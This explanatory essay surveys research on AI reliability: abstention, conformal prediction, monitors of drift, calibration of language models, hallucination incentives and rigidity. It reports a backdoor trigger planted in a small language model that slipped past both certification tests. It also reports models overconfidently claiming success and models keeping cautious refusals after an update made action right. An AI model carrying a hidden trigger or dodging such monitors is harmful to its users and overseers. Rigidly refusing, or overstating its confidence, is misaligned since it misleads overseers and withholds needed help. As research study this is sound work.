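A system can also abstain on doubtful cases, even if it can't identify the reason for doubt. A risk-coverage curve shows how much this helps. To draw one, a tester ranks cases by a warning signal, such as confidence, lets the system answer only the most trusted share, and plots the error rate on those answers against the share answered.

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, an August 2026 preprint, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis trained two classifiers to predict whether a post would be popular, one on Telegram posts about war and the other on Reddit posts about climate. They then tested both on later posts.

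| Share of posts answered | Error rate, Telegram | Error rate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.2% | 32.4% |
| 90% | 27.1% | 30.7% |
| 70% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 18.9% | 23.4% |

These figures imply an error rate of 39.5% on the half of the Telegram posts the system would refuse to answer. The signal finds the riskier posts, but about 60% of the refused answers would have been right. The preprint's headline 28% cut in error matches the Reddit result when half the posts go unanswered.

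Abstention works only as well as the signal that triggers it. In the Telegram data, a classifier trained on posts from January 2026 was confidently wrong on 2% of that month's posts and 9% of May's. A confidence threshold chosen in January would have let more errors through each month.

### Conformal prediction

Instead of one answer with a confidence, conformal prediction gives a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, say 90%. It works as follows:

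1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With a cut-off of 0.7, the list contains every answer with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives a patient a 55% probability of pneumonia, 35% of bronchitis and 10% of influenza, the list contains pneumonia and bronchitis.

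The guarantee assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, though a poor model produces longer lists. But the 90% is an average over all cases, so a system could reach it with 92% for adults and 60% for children, if children are rare enough.

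A change of distribution breaks exchangeability. Shakhovska and colleagues used posts from January to calibrate lists of possible answers, aiming to include the right answer 90% of the time. The lists contained it for 93% of posts in January but only 82% by May. In another test, on encyclopedia entries increasingly unlike the training examples, the rate fell from 90% to 45%. These drops could not be detected from the lists without labeling new cases. A weighted version of the method can correct for a limited covariate shift, but not for an arbitrary change.

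### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose combining conformal prediction with a check on how the model reaches its answers. Their "competence envelope" is the range of operating conditions in which a system passes both tests. The conditions vary by how far the data have drifted, how little training data there was, how much someone has tampered with the data, and how limited the hardware is.

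The first test requires the conformal lists to contain the right answer at least 88% of the time. The second compares φ, a list of how much the model relies on each input feature, with a reference list φ₀:

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀)

A model that weights its features in the same proportions as the reference has an S of 0, and the envelope allows values up to 0.20. In the Telegram experiments, the two tests detected different problems. Drift made the conformal lists less reliable but hardly affected S. Cutting the training set from 4,000 posts to 300 raised S from 0.13 to 0.33, although the lists still met their target in January.

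The argument for the second test is a theorem about two models that differ only in that one gives a large weight to a feature that is zero in every test case. No test of their predictions on those cases can tell them apart. In a constructed example, both models were 82% accurate until the feature appeared, when the one with the large weight fell to 41%. This is an extreme case of underspecification, in which different models get equal test scores.

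The theorem shows that testing predictions is not enough, but it does not establish that checking explanations would be sufficient. Shakhovska and colleagues planted a trigger phrase in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, which made it misclassify nearly every post containing the phrase. The conformal test on clean posts failed to detect this. The explanation test also failed, because none of the posts used in it contained the phrase. They report this as a boundary case.

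They also say that the explanation test is easiest to interpret for linear models and decision trees, and that its results for the language model were noisy. The test needs access to a model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. They don't claim a guarantee under unrestricted shift. No certificate can hold far outside the envelope, so the system should abstain there.

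To know when it has left the envelope, a system needs a monitor that works without labels for the new cases. Shakhovska and colleagues describe one that combines drift, explanation stability and uncertainty. However, the monitor values in their supplement are based on uncertainty alone: the average of 1 minus the model's confidence in its answer. This is the error rate that the model's own confidence implies, so it can be compared directly with the actual error rate on Telegram:

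| Month in 2026 | Implied error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21.2% | 13.4% |
| February | 23.2% | 24.0% |
| March | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| April | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| May | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The actual error rate rose by 21 points, but the implied rate rose by only 3, with no increase after March. Their rank correlation is 0.60 on Telegram and 0.90 on Reddit, but each figure is based on only five periods. The preprint also claims that the monitor anticipates errors "up to six years ahead", though the Reddit test ran only from 2019 to 2023.

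Another of their experiments gives better evidence for monitoring the inputs themselves. They combined a classifier that reads Reddit posts with one that uses data on authors and communities, then corrupted the text. Weighting the two by confidence gave a 45% error rate, no better than a simple average, because the text classifier remained confident. Giving less weight to the classifier whose inputs had drifted reduced this to 31%. But with both inputs intact, the drift method had an error rate of 25.4%, against 22.7% for the simple average. The drift method also measures drift over many posts at once, so it can detect a broken data feed but not a single unusual post.

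### Warnings from rules and from networks

For inputs outside a system's vocabulary, MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a more usable warning than low confidence because it needed no threshold and showed the physician which entry the program could not use. Image classifiers have no natural equivalent, since an image of a letter is as valid an input to a digit classifier as an image of a digit. Developers can add a check that every file sent to a pneumonia detector is a chest X-ray, but they have to think of each check in advance.

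A neural network's confidence can be a better guide to doubtful cases within its scope than the certainty factors of the expert system MYCIN. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence on familiar images roughly matches its accuracy, whereas a physician could not read MYCIN's certainty factors as probabilities.

Expert systems and classifiers are both weakest when an input looks acceptable but they cannot give the right response, as in MYCIN's cholera case. A classifier shown an object outside its categories also has to give a wrong answer, but its confidence tends to be somewhat lower than on familiar objects. In Hein and colleagues' test, a confidence threshold that rejected 5% of familiar photographs rejected 28% of those from other categories. That is poor detection, but MYCIN gave physicians no comparable signal.

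## Whether language models know what they cannot do

To say "I don't know" at the right times, a language model needs to judge whether an answer it has given is right, predict whether it can do a task before starting, and abstain when it is likely to fail. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might rate its wrong answers as doubtful when asked, but never mention the doubt otherwise. In this section, a model "knows" its limits only in the sense that its statements or internal activity predict whether it will be right.

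### Judging short answers

The best-known early evidence that language models can judge what they know comes from an Anthropic paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Models answered questions and then estimated the probability that their answers were true. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. Their estimates for open-ended answers were also encouraging, and improved when a model was shown several of its own attempts before judging one.

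Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, without first proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predicted probability rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant document or a hint for a mathematics problem. The predictions carried over partly to new kinds of task, but they were less well calibrated there. This is a serious weakness in a warning system, because users need warnings most on unfamiliar tasks.

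### Signals for familiar names

Researchers can also look for self-knowledge inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate components. Some components indicated whether the model recognised an athlete, film or other named entity as one it could recall facts about.

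Ferrando and colleagues found these components in a base model, one not yet trained to chat. The same components affected whether the chat version refused to answer, so chat training apparently reused an existing mechanism. The components also disrupted later parts of the network that normally carry facts about a name to the position where the model writes its answer.

This mechanism suggests one way a model might invent an answer when it recognises a name but lacks a particular fact about the person. If a scientist's name appears on many papers, the model may treat her as familiar even though her birthday was not in its training data. The signal that would have led to a refusal is then absent, and the model produces a date. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it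 knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The paper did not examine the model's internal activity, so a false signal of familiarity is only a possible cause.

An accurate internal signal doesn't guarantee abstention either. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to say that a problem has no solution.

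### Predicting success on longer tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began by asking models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, but Anthropic's Claude models were an exception and improved from one version to the next.

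Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a solved task and charging $1 for a failed one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

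Claude 3.5 Sonnet was soon accepting only about half the contracts, and its profits rose because the ones it declined were worse than average. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling the tasks it could do from those it could not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models remained overconfident despite their record of failures.

In the last experiment, models attempted 499 real software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls each, and estimated after every call how likely they were to succeed. The newest of the ten models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they would eventually fail. Reasoning models predicted their success no better than the others.

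*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on 100 harder repairs. One copy of a model attempted the repair and another estimated its chance of success. In one set-up, the second copy could read the code beforehand but not run it. In others, it examined the finished repair, either to verify it or to look for bugs. The table gives average confidence when verifying, and discrimination, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

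| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence when verifying | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Discrimination before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination when verifying | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the attempt than when verifying the repair, although they had less information beforehand. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair falsely reassures the model. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

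Looking for bugs made the models less overconfident, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence in good and bad repairs by about the same amount. Rescaling the original estimates reduced the calibration error to 1%, compared with 30% for the bug search, though a user can't tell which repairs to check from better calibration alone.

Asking another company's model would not have helped much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction, before the attempt, about whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Presumably they nearly always agreed that the repair would succeed.

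Stated confidence may also depend on the wording of the question. Kaddour and colleagues asked for estimates during the work too, but their prompt mentioned possible signs of confusion. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and the drop was slightly larger on tasks the model went on to solve. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so the prompt may not fully explain the difference.

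### Questions that have no answer

If a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, the model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some lack information or are unclear about what the user wants. Others rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer.

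Abstaining included saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty and pointing out what was missing. Another language model classified each response as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

The 20 models tested almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer yet, but almost never on a medical set with missing patient details. Model size made hardly any difference. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as the version with 8 billion.

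Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics problems from which the researchers had deleted necessary facts, although mathematics was a focus of the reasoning training. Letting one of the models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed the same or got worse.

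The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer, and sometimes they invented the missing fact. This suggests that they could partly recognise the problem but did not act on it. A prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals, which is further evidence of this.

The likely cause is training on problems that all have answers, with rewards only for correct ones. AbstentionBench also tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers published a copy from each stage of its training. The first two stages mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check, made abstention worse.

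The newest models in these tests were o1, from 2024, and two open reasoning models from early 2025. Results for o1 with different amounts of reasoning were mixed, so longer reasoning may not necessarily cause the harm.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues offer a more general explanation for confident falsehoods, often called hallucinations. They begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, so they turn the model into a classifier. Given a mix of half valid statements and half random errors, the classifier accepts every statement to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

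err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_class is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong, |V|/|E| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of statements and both |V|/|E| and δ are tiny, at least about 20% of the model's output is wrong.

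No pattern connects birthdays to names, so a model that hasn't learned a person's birthday can only guess among 365 dates. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, they expect the model to get at least about 20% of the birthdays it states wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate its training text poorly.

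Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions without guessing. One abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets about ten right and scores about 70. A developer who chooses by score will prefer the model that guesses.

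The proposed remedy is to charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and to state the threshold t in the instructions. If c is the probability that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The paper prints two, but its formula gives three. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and take zero. At 80% confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Under this rule, the model that guessed on 40 questions would score 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that abstained would still score 60.

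*Nature* published a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in May 2026.

### What the incentive account leaves unexplained

The proofs and review of benchmarks in the 2025 paper show that guessing is the best policy under the scoring used in common tests, but they don't show that the tests made models guess. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and compare how often they abstain.

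The account also takes the model's confidence as given and explains how the model acts on it. Barkan and colleagues' contracts set a clear penalty for failure, and the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. They lost money, or failed to earn it, because those estimates were too high. Rewarding confident answers in training might also inflate a model's estimates, but the calculation about guessing doesn't show this.

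A penalty for wrong answers also can't help a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If the model gives every repair a 35% chance of success and the threshold for attempting one is 50%, its best policy is to decline them all. That prevents its errors, but also the 35% of repairs it would have completed.

Human feedback may be another cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that developers train models on human ratings, and that raters prefer responses that agree with them. A model could therefore learn to accept a user's false premise even if no benchmark rewarded it for guessing.

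It also cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. The two claims are compatible if they define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between the model's output and the correct answer, which would presumably include "I don't know", while OpenAI counts only false statements. A model can avoid all false statements by refusing every question, so the practical problem is to abstain selectively.

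### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

Making a model more capable can increase its errors if it also becomes more willing to answer. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger and more extensively trained models did better on difficult tasks but avoided fewer questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, said that the models gave plausible but incorrect answers instead of avoiding questions, and that they became less reliable on simpler ones.

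A model can become more accurate and less reliable at once. Suppose an older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and avoids 30. A newer one answers 65 correctly and 33 incorrectly, and avoids two. The newer model has a better score, but it gives 13 more wrong answers, and 66% of the answers it gives are right, compared with 71% for the older model.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples in which newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted tasks beyond their ability. The examples show that the behaviour persisted, but not how common it was.

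Live in the Future, a secondary source, provides some evidence from 2026. It reports that GPT-5.5 had a record accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, but a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly, GPT-5.5 answered roughly 38% of the questions wrongly and abstained on about 5%. One model's result on one test doesn't establish a trend, but it does show that a model can set a record for accuracy while rarely declining to answer.

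### When users do not object

If a model gives no warning of an error, its user has to notice it. Wout Schellaert, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that people rely too much on the models and cannot recognise incorrect results at different levels of difficulty.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied how often users show that something has gone wrong. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and it found some kind of failure in 62,557. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so a company that looked only for complaints would miss most of the failures. The user gave a clear sign, such as a complaint or correction, in 12%, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

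Users may have noticed some of the invisible failures, though. The most common pattern was an abrupt end to the conversation, and some of those users may have left because of the error. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, so users had little opportunity to object. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. The more worrying pattern, also among the three most common, is a wrong answer that the model states with complete confidence and the user accepts.

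The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them based on a list of signals that it and two other models had extracted, rather than on the conversations themselves. GPT-5.4's labels matched about 94% of the time on a sample of 10,000, but matching labels can still be wrong.

Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single-message prompts to four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to see whether they fail in the same way. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The fall is encouraging, although Claude Opus 4.6 graded some of its own replies. The invisibility is less informative, because no user saw the new replies and so nobody could have objected to them.

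Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that users in this area are often experts and that errors in code are relatively easy to check. McCarthy similarly relied on a physician to see that MYCIN's cholera patient needed more than an antibiotic. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness usually can't catch such an error.

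## Whether the four failures go together

An AI system can have any one of the four failures without the others, but a single defect might still cause all four. If it does, a model that improves on one should usually improve on the rest, and developers could look for one remedy. Reliability engineers tend to assume instead that the failures have separate causes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists brittleness, miscalibration and shortcut learning as separate model failures, in an analysis meant to find the causes and controls for each way a system can fail.

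### What a common cause would predict

Researchers can look for a common cause by testing many models for several failures and correlating the results. A positive correlation is not enough, because newer models are better at most things. Suppose that accuracy correlates at 0.7 with calibration and at 0.7 with stability under rewording. Calibration and stability will then correlate at about

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

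even if accuracy is the only thing that connects them. A separate common cause would have to produce a stronger correlation than this, or one that remains among equally accurate models.

Some measures also improve automatically with accuracy. For example, the score for run-to-run consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)² for a system with average accuracy a. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

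### Fifteen models as agents

Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and on 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight booking, from τ-bench.

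The researchers repeated and reworded the tasks, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and the order of fields in a database's reply. The table shows what each measure tests and how the models did.

| Measure | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Failure without warning | Noticeably better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Failure without warning | Generally better on customer service, but not on GAIA |
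| Accuracy with reworded tasks | Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | Varies widely, with modest gains in the newest models |
| Accuracy with changed data formats | Sensitivity to irrelevant changes | High in most models |
| Accuracy with tool faults | Graceful degradation when tools fail | High in most models |
| Run-to-run consistency | None of the four failures | Low in all models |

Even the two measures of failure without warning did not improve together on GAIA. Newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate but not at predicting which tasks they would fail. Larger models were generally better calibrated than smaller ones, but often less consistent from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task, so the one they use varies more.

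They also call it counterintuitive that agents cope with broken tools but not always with a reworded request. One likely reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which prompts the agent to try again, while an agent that misreads a request gets no such signal.

Sensitivity to wording also depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the researchers reworded customer-service requests, but several lost a lot on GAIA. In customer service, only a few sequences of actions make sense, so a slight misreading does limited harm, whereas on GAIA it can send the agent into a different web search. A model's sensitivity score on one test may therefore not predict its score on another.

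GAIA's three levels of difficulty allow a rough check on whether other failures get worse as tasks become harder. Calibration and discrimination were modestly worse on harder tasks, though this varied between models. For most models, tool faults and changed data formats did about the same harm at every level. Three levels are too few to show how sharply accuracy falls, and the study did not test transfer to a new source of data, so it covers only two of the four failures well.

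The evidence has other limits. Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each. An agent that succeeds on 80% of the customer-service tasks fails only about five, so its discrimination score depends heavily on those few. Discrimination on these tasks trended upward on average, but most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out their successes. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

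Errors in a benchmark can also distort one measure more than another. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 contained mistakes. Removing those tasks did not reliably improve consistency, but it improved calibration in particular, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Fifteen models are also too few to estimate correlations well. A correlation of 0.5 among 15 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.8, and models from the same company are not fully independent. The uneven trends are good evidence against a very strong common cause, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

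One objection to the whole approach is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder tests. The objection also partly holds for imperfect models, since higher accuracy raises the minimum consistency. It applies less to warnings, because an agent that is right 99% of the time may still give its users no way to identify the other 1%.

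### Altered photographs and new ones

Image classifiers provide a much larger sample. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used existing photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or adversarial changes, and these mainly test sensitivity. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, and these test transfer.

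More accurate models tend to do better on both altered and new photographs, so the researchers measured effective robustness, which corrects for overall accuracy. Robustness to altered photographs predicted robustness to new ones only weakly at best. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, but three of the best models gained only about one to two percentage points, and another model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

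Adversarially trained models were a partial exception. A classifier may label two neighbouring video frames differently even when they look almost identical to people. On two tests for this problem, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness. But they were less accurate to begin with, and on the first test, adversarial training lowered one standard network's accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

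This exception fits the distinction between sensitivity and transfer. Adversarial training also protected models against small changes that occur naturally in video, but it mostly did not help with photographs from new sources.

These models are now old, and *LAION-C* (2025) points out that the standard tests of shift have become easier for models trained on images from much of the web. Models trained this way are still sensitive, however. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edit, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust, and that the edits also reduced accuracy when other programs used the models' output. Further training made the models more robust without making them less useful. This suggests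 that sensitivity has to be fixed separately, but it doesn't show whether robustness to edits now predicts robustness to new sources.

### Keeping an answer that should change

A model can also be too stable. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* tested 12 language models on situations with several possible actions, then added an update that made a different action right. In one example, a process on a file server looks like a routine backup job, so the cautious choice is to log it and wait. Then a monitor shows that the process is encrypting thousands of files, and the right choice becomes stopping it immediately.

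The failure rate is the share of initially correct answers that a model wrongly keeps after the update. It averaged 32.4% on safety questions and 15.1% on everyday commonsense questions. Every model did worse on safety, but the gap varied greatly:

| | Safety | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.2% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
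| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |

Models that were accurate before the update were not reliably flexible after it. On questions about sharing a limited resource, all 12 models were more than 90% accurate at first, but their failure rates ranged from 13.7% to 90.0%. In the published figures, the more accurate models tended to fail more often, with a correlation of 0.57 between accuracy and failure. This may be chance, because there are only 12 models and their accuracies differ by only six points.

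The failure rates on safety and commonsense questions correlate at 0.65 across models, or 0.52 without Llama 3.1 8B, the extreme case. Models that stick to an answer on one subject tend to do so on the other, which suggests that this failure is partly a general trait. But that doesn't explain why the rate is twice as high on safety questions as on commonsense questions.

The models' written explanations suggest that training caused the difference. In 121 failures from 11 models, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B took the update into account every time. In 76% of the failures, the model said it would refuse that kind of action whatever the situation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its failures. According to the paper, some of this may be reasonable caution, because a false update from a user would look the same.

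Rigidity and sensitivity are opposing failures. A program that ignored every update would never react to an irrelevant one, but it would also fail every test for rigidity. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* warns that making models more willing to accept updates could make them easier to manipulate. A developer may therefore have to accept more of one failure to reduce another, which would be odd if both came from a single defect.

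### Too little general knowledge

The oldest single-cause explanation is that programs lack the general knowledge that people fall back on outside their specialities. Lenat and colleagues included in this knowledge the facts in an encyclopedia, the common sense that encyclopedias omit because readers already have it, and specific knowledge from unrelated fields. People use knowledge from unrelated fields by analogy, as when a doctor who is out of ideas thinks of a disease as an enemy to contain. A program with enough knowledge would also be easier to extend, since it could compare each new fact with similar ones it already had.

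This explanation predicts that broader knowledge will make performance fall more gradually outside a speciality and improve transfer. Language models are an unplanned test because they contain far more general knowledge than any expert system did. They can attempt a much wider range of tasks, which supports the prediction, as does the benefit of varied training data in Taori and colleagues' experiments. But broad knowledge has not reliably made models better at identifying their own errors or less sensitive to rewording. In the context experiment, most models had identified the decisive fact and still chose wrongly.

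A defender could reply that language models store their knowledge in the wrong form. Lenat and colleagues wanted a program to record the reasons for its facts and reason with them, which training on text doesn't guarantee. This is fair, but it changes the explanation from how much a system knows to how it organises that knowledge.

### No model of the world

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, among others, argues that neural networks fail because they learn statistical patterns without building a reliable model of the things those patterns describe. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) offers one reason such a model might be missing: systems that learn only by observation struggle to tell correlation from causation.

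This explanation covers more of the four failures than the others do. A system that reasoned from a model of the situation should give the same answer however the situation is described. It should ignore a hospital's marker on an X-ray, because the marker doesn't cause disease, and it should become less confident when events contradict its predictions. Reduced sensitivity to wording, better transfer and better warnings should therefore occur together, even among equally accurate systems.

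The results of Rabanser and colleagues don't show such a pattern. The context experiment also suggests that a missing world model isn't the whole explanation. A model that couldn't represent a changed situation should fail about as often on everyday questions as on safety questions, but the 12 models failed half as often on everyday questions.

World models could instead be good in some areas and poor in others. An agent might understand flight bookings well and web research badly, which would explain why rewording does more harm on GAIA. Brittleness would then come from many local gaps, and filling one may not fix the others. GPT-6 Astra would be a good system to test because it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. If a missing world model causes the other failures, Astra should also be less sensitive to rewording and better at predicting its own errors than equally accurate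 models that can't work out such rules.

### Adaptation outside the system

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* attributes brittleness to a system's reliance on people to adapt it. It calls a system narrow if a person has to retrain it or rewrite its prompt whenever circumstances require different behaviour. A larger model may be brittle in fewer places, but it still depends on someone to notice and correct each problem. The book's argument is theoretical, and it reports no experiments.

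Dupoux and colleagues make the same diagnosis in more detail. They say AI models learn essentially nothing once people start using them, unlike a child, who decides when to watch, when to experiment and what to pay attention to. More training data can't fully solve this, because the real world always produces new cases and keeps changing. They propose a system that learns by observation and action, with a controller that switches between the two.

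If this explanation is right, any fixed system will eventually transfer poorly, however large it is, and a system that can learn from use will recover. This fits the tumour detector, which can't learn from its mistakes at a new hospital. The explanation predicts much less about how fixed models differ. All 12 models in the context experiment had stopped learning, yet their failure rates on safety questions ranged from 16% to 78%. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer on the first day of use, before the world has had time to change.

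The book's argument does account for the improvement in calibration, because developers achieved it by training new models. But learning during use would not necessarily improve a system's warnings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was told after each programming contract whether it had succeeded, it became more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* acknowledges that self-adaptation also has a drawback. Regulators can cap the error rate of a fixed system for a defined kind of input because its behaviour stays the same after testing. A system that keeps changing itself might transfer better to new conditions, but its earlier test results would be a less reliable guide to when it will fail.
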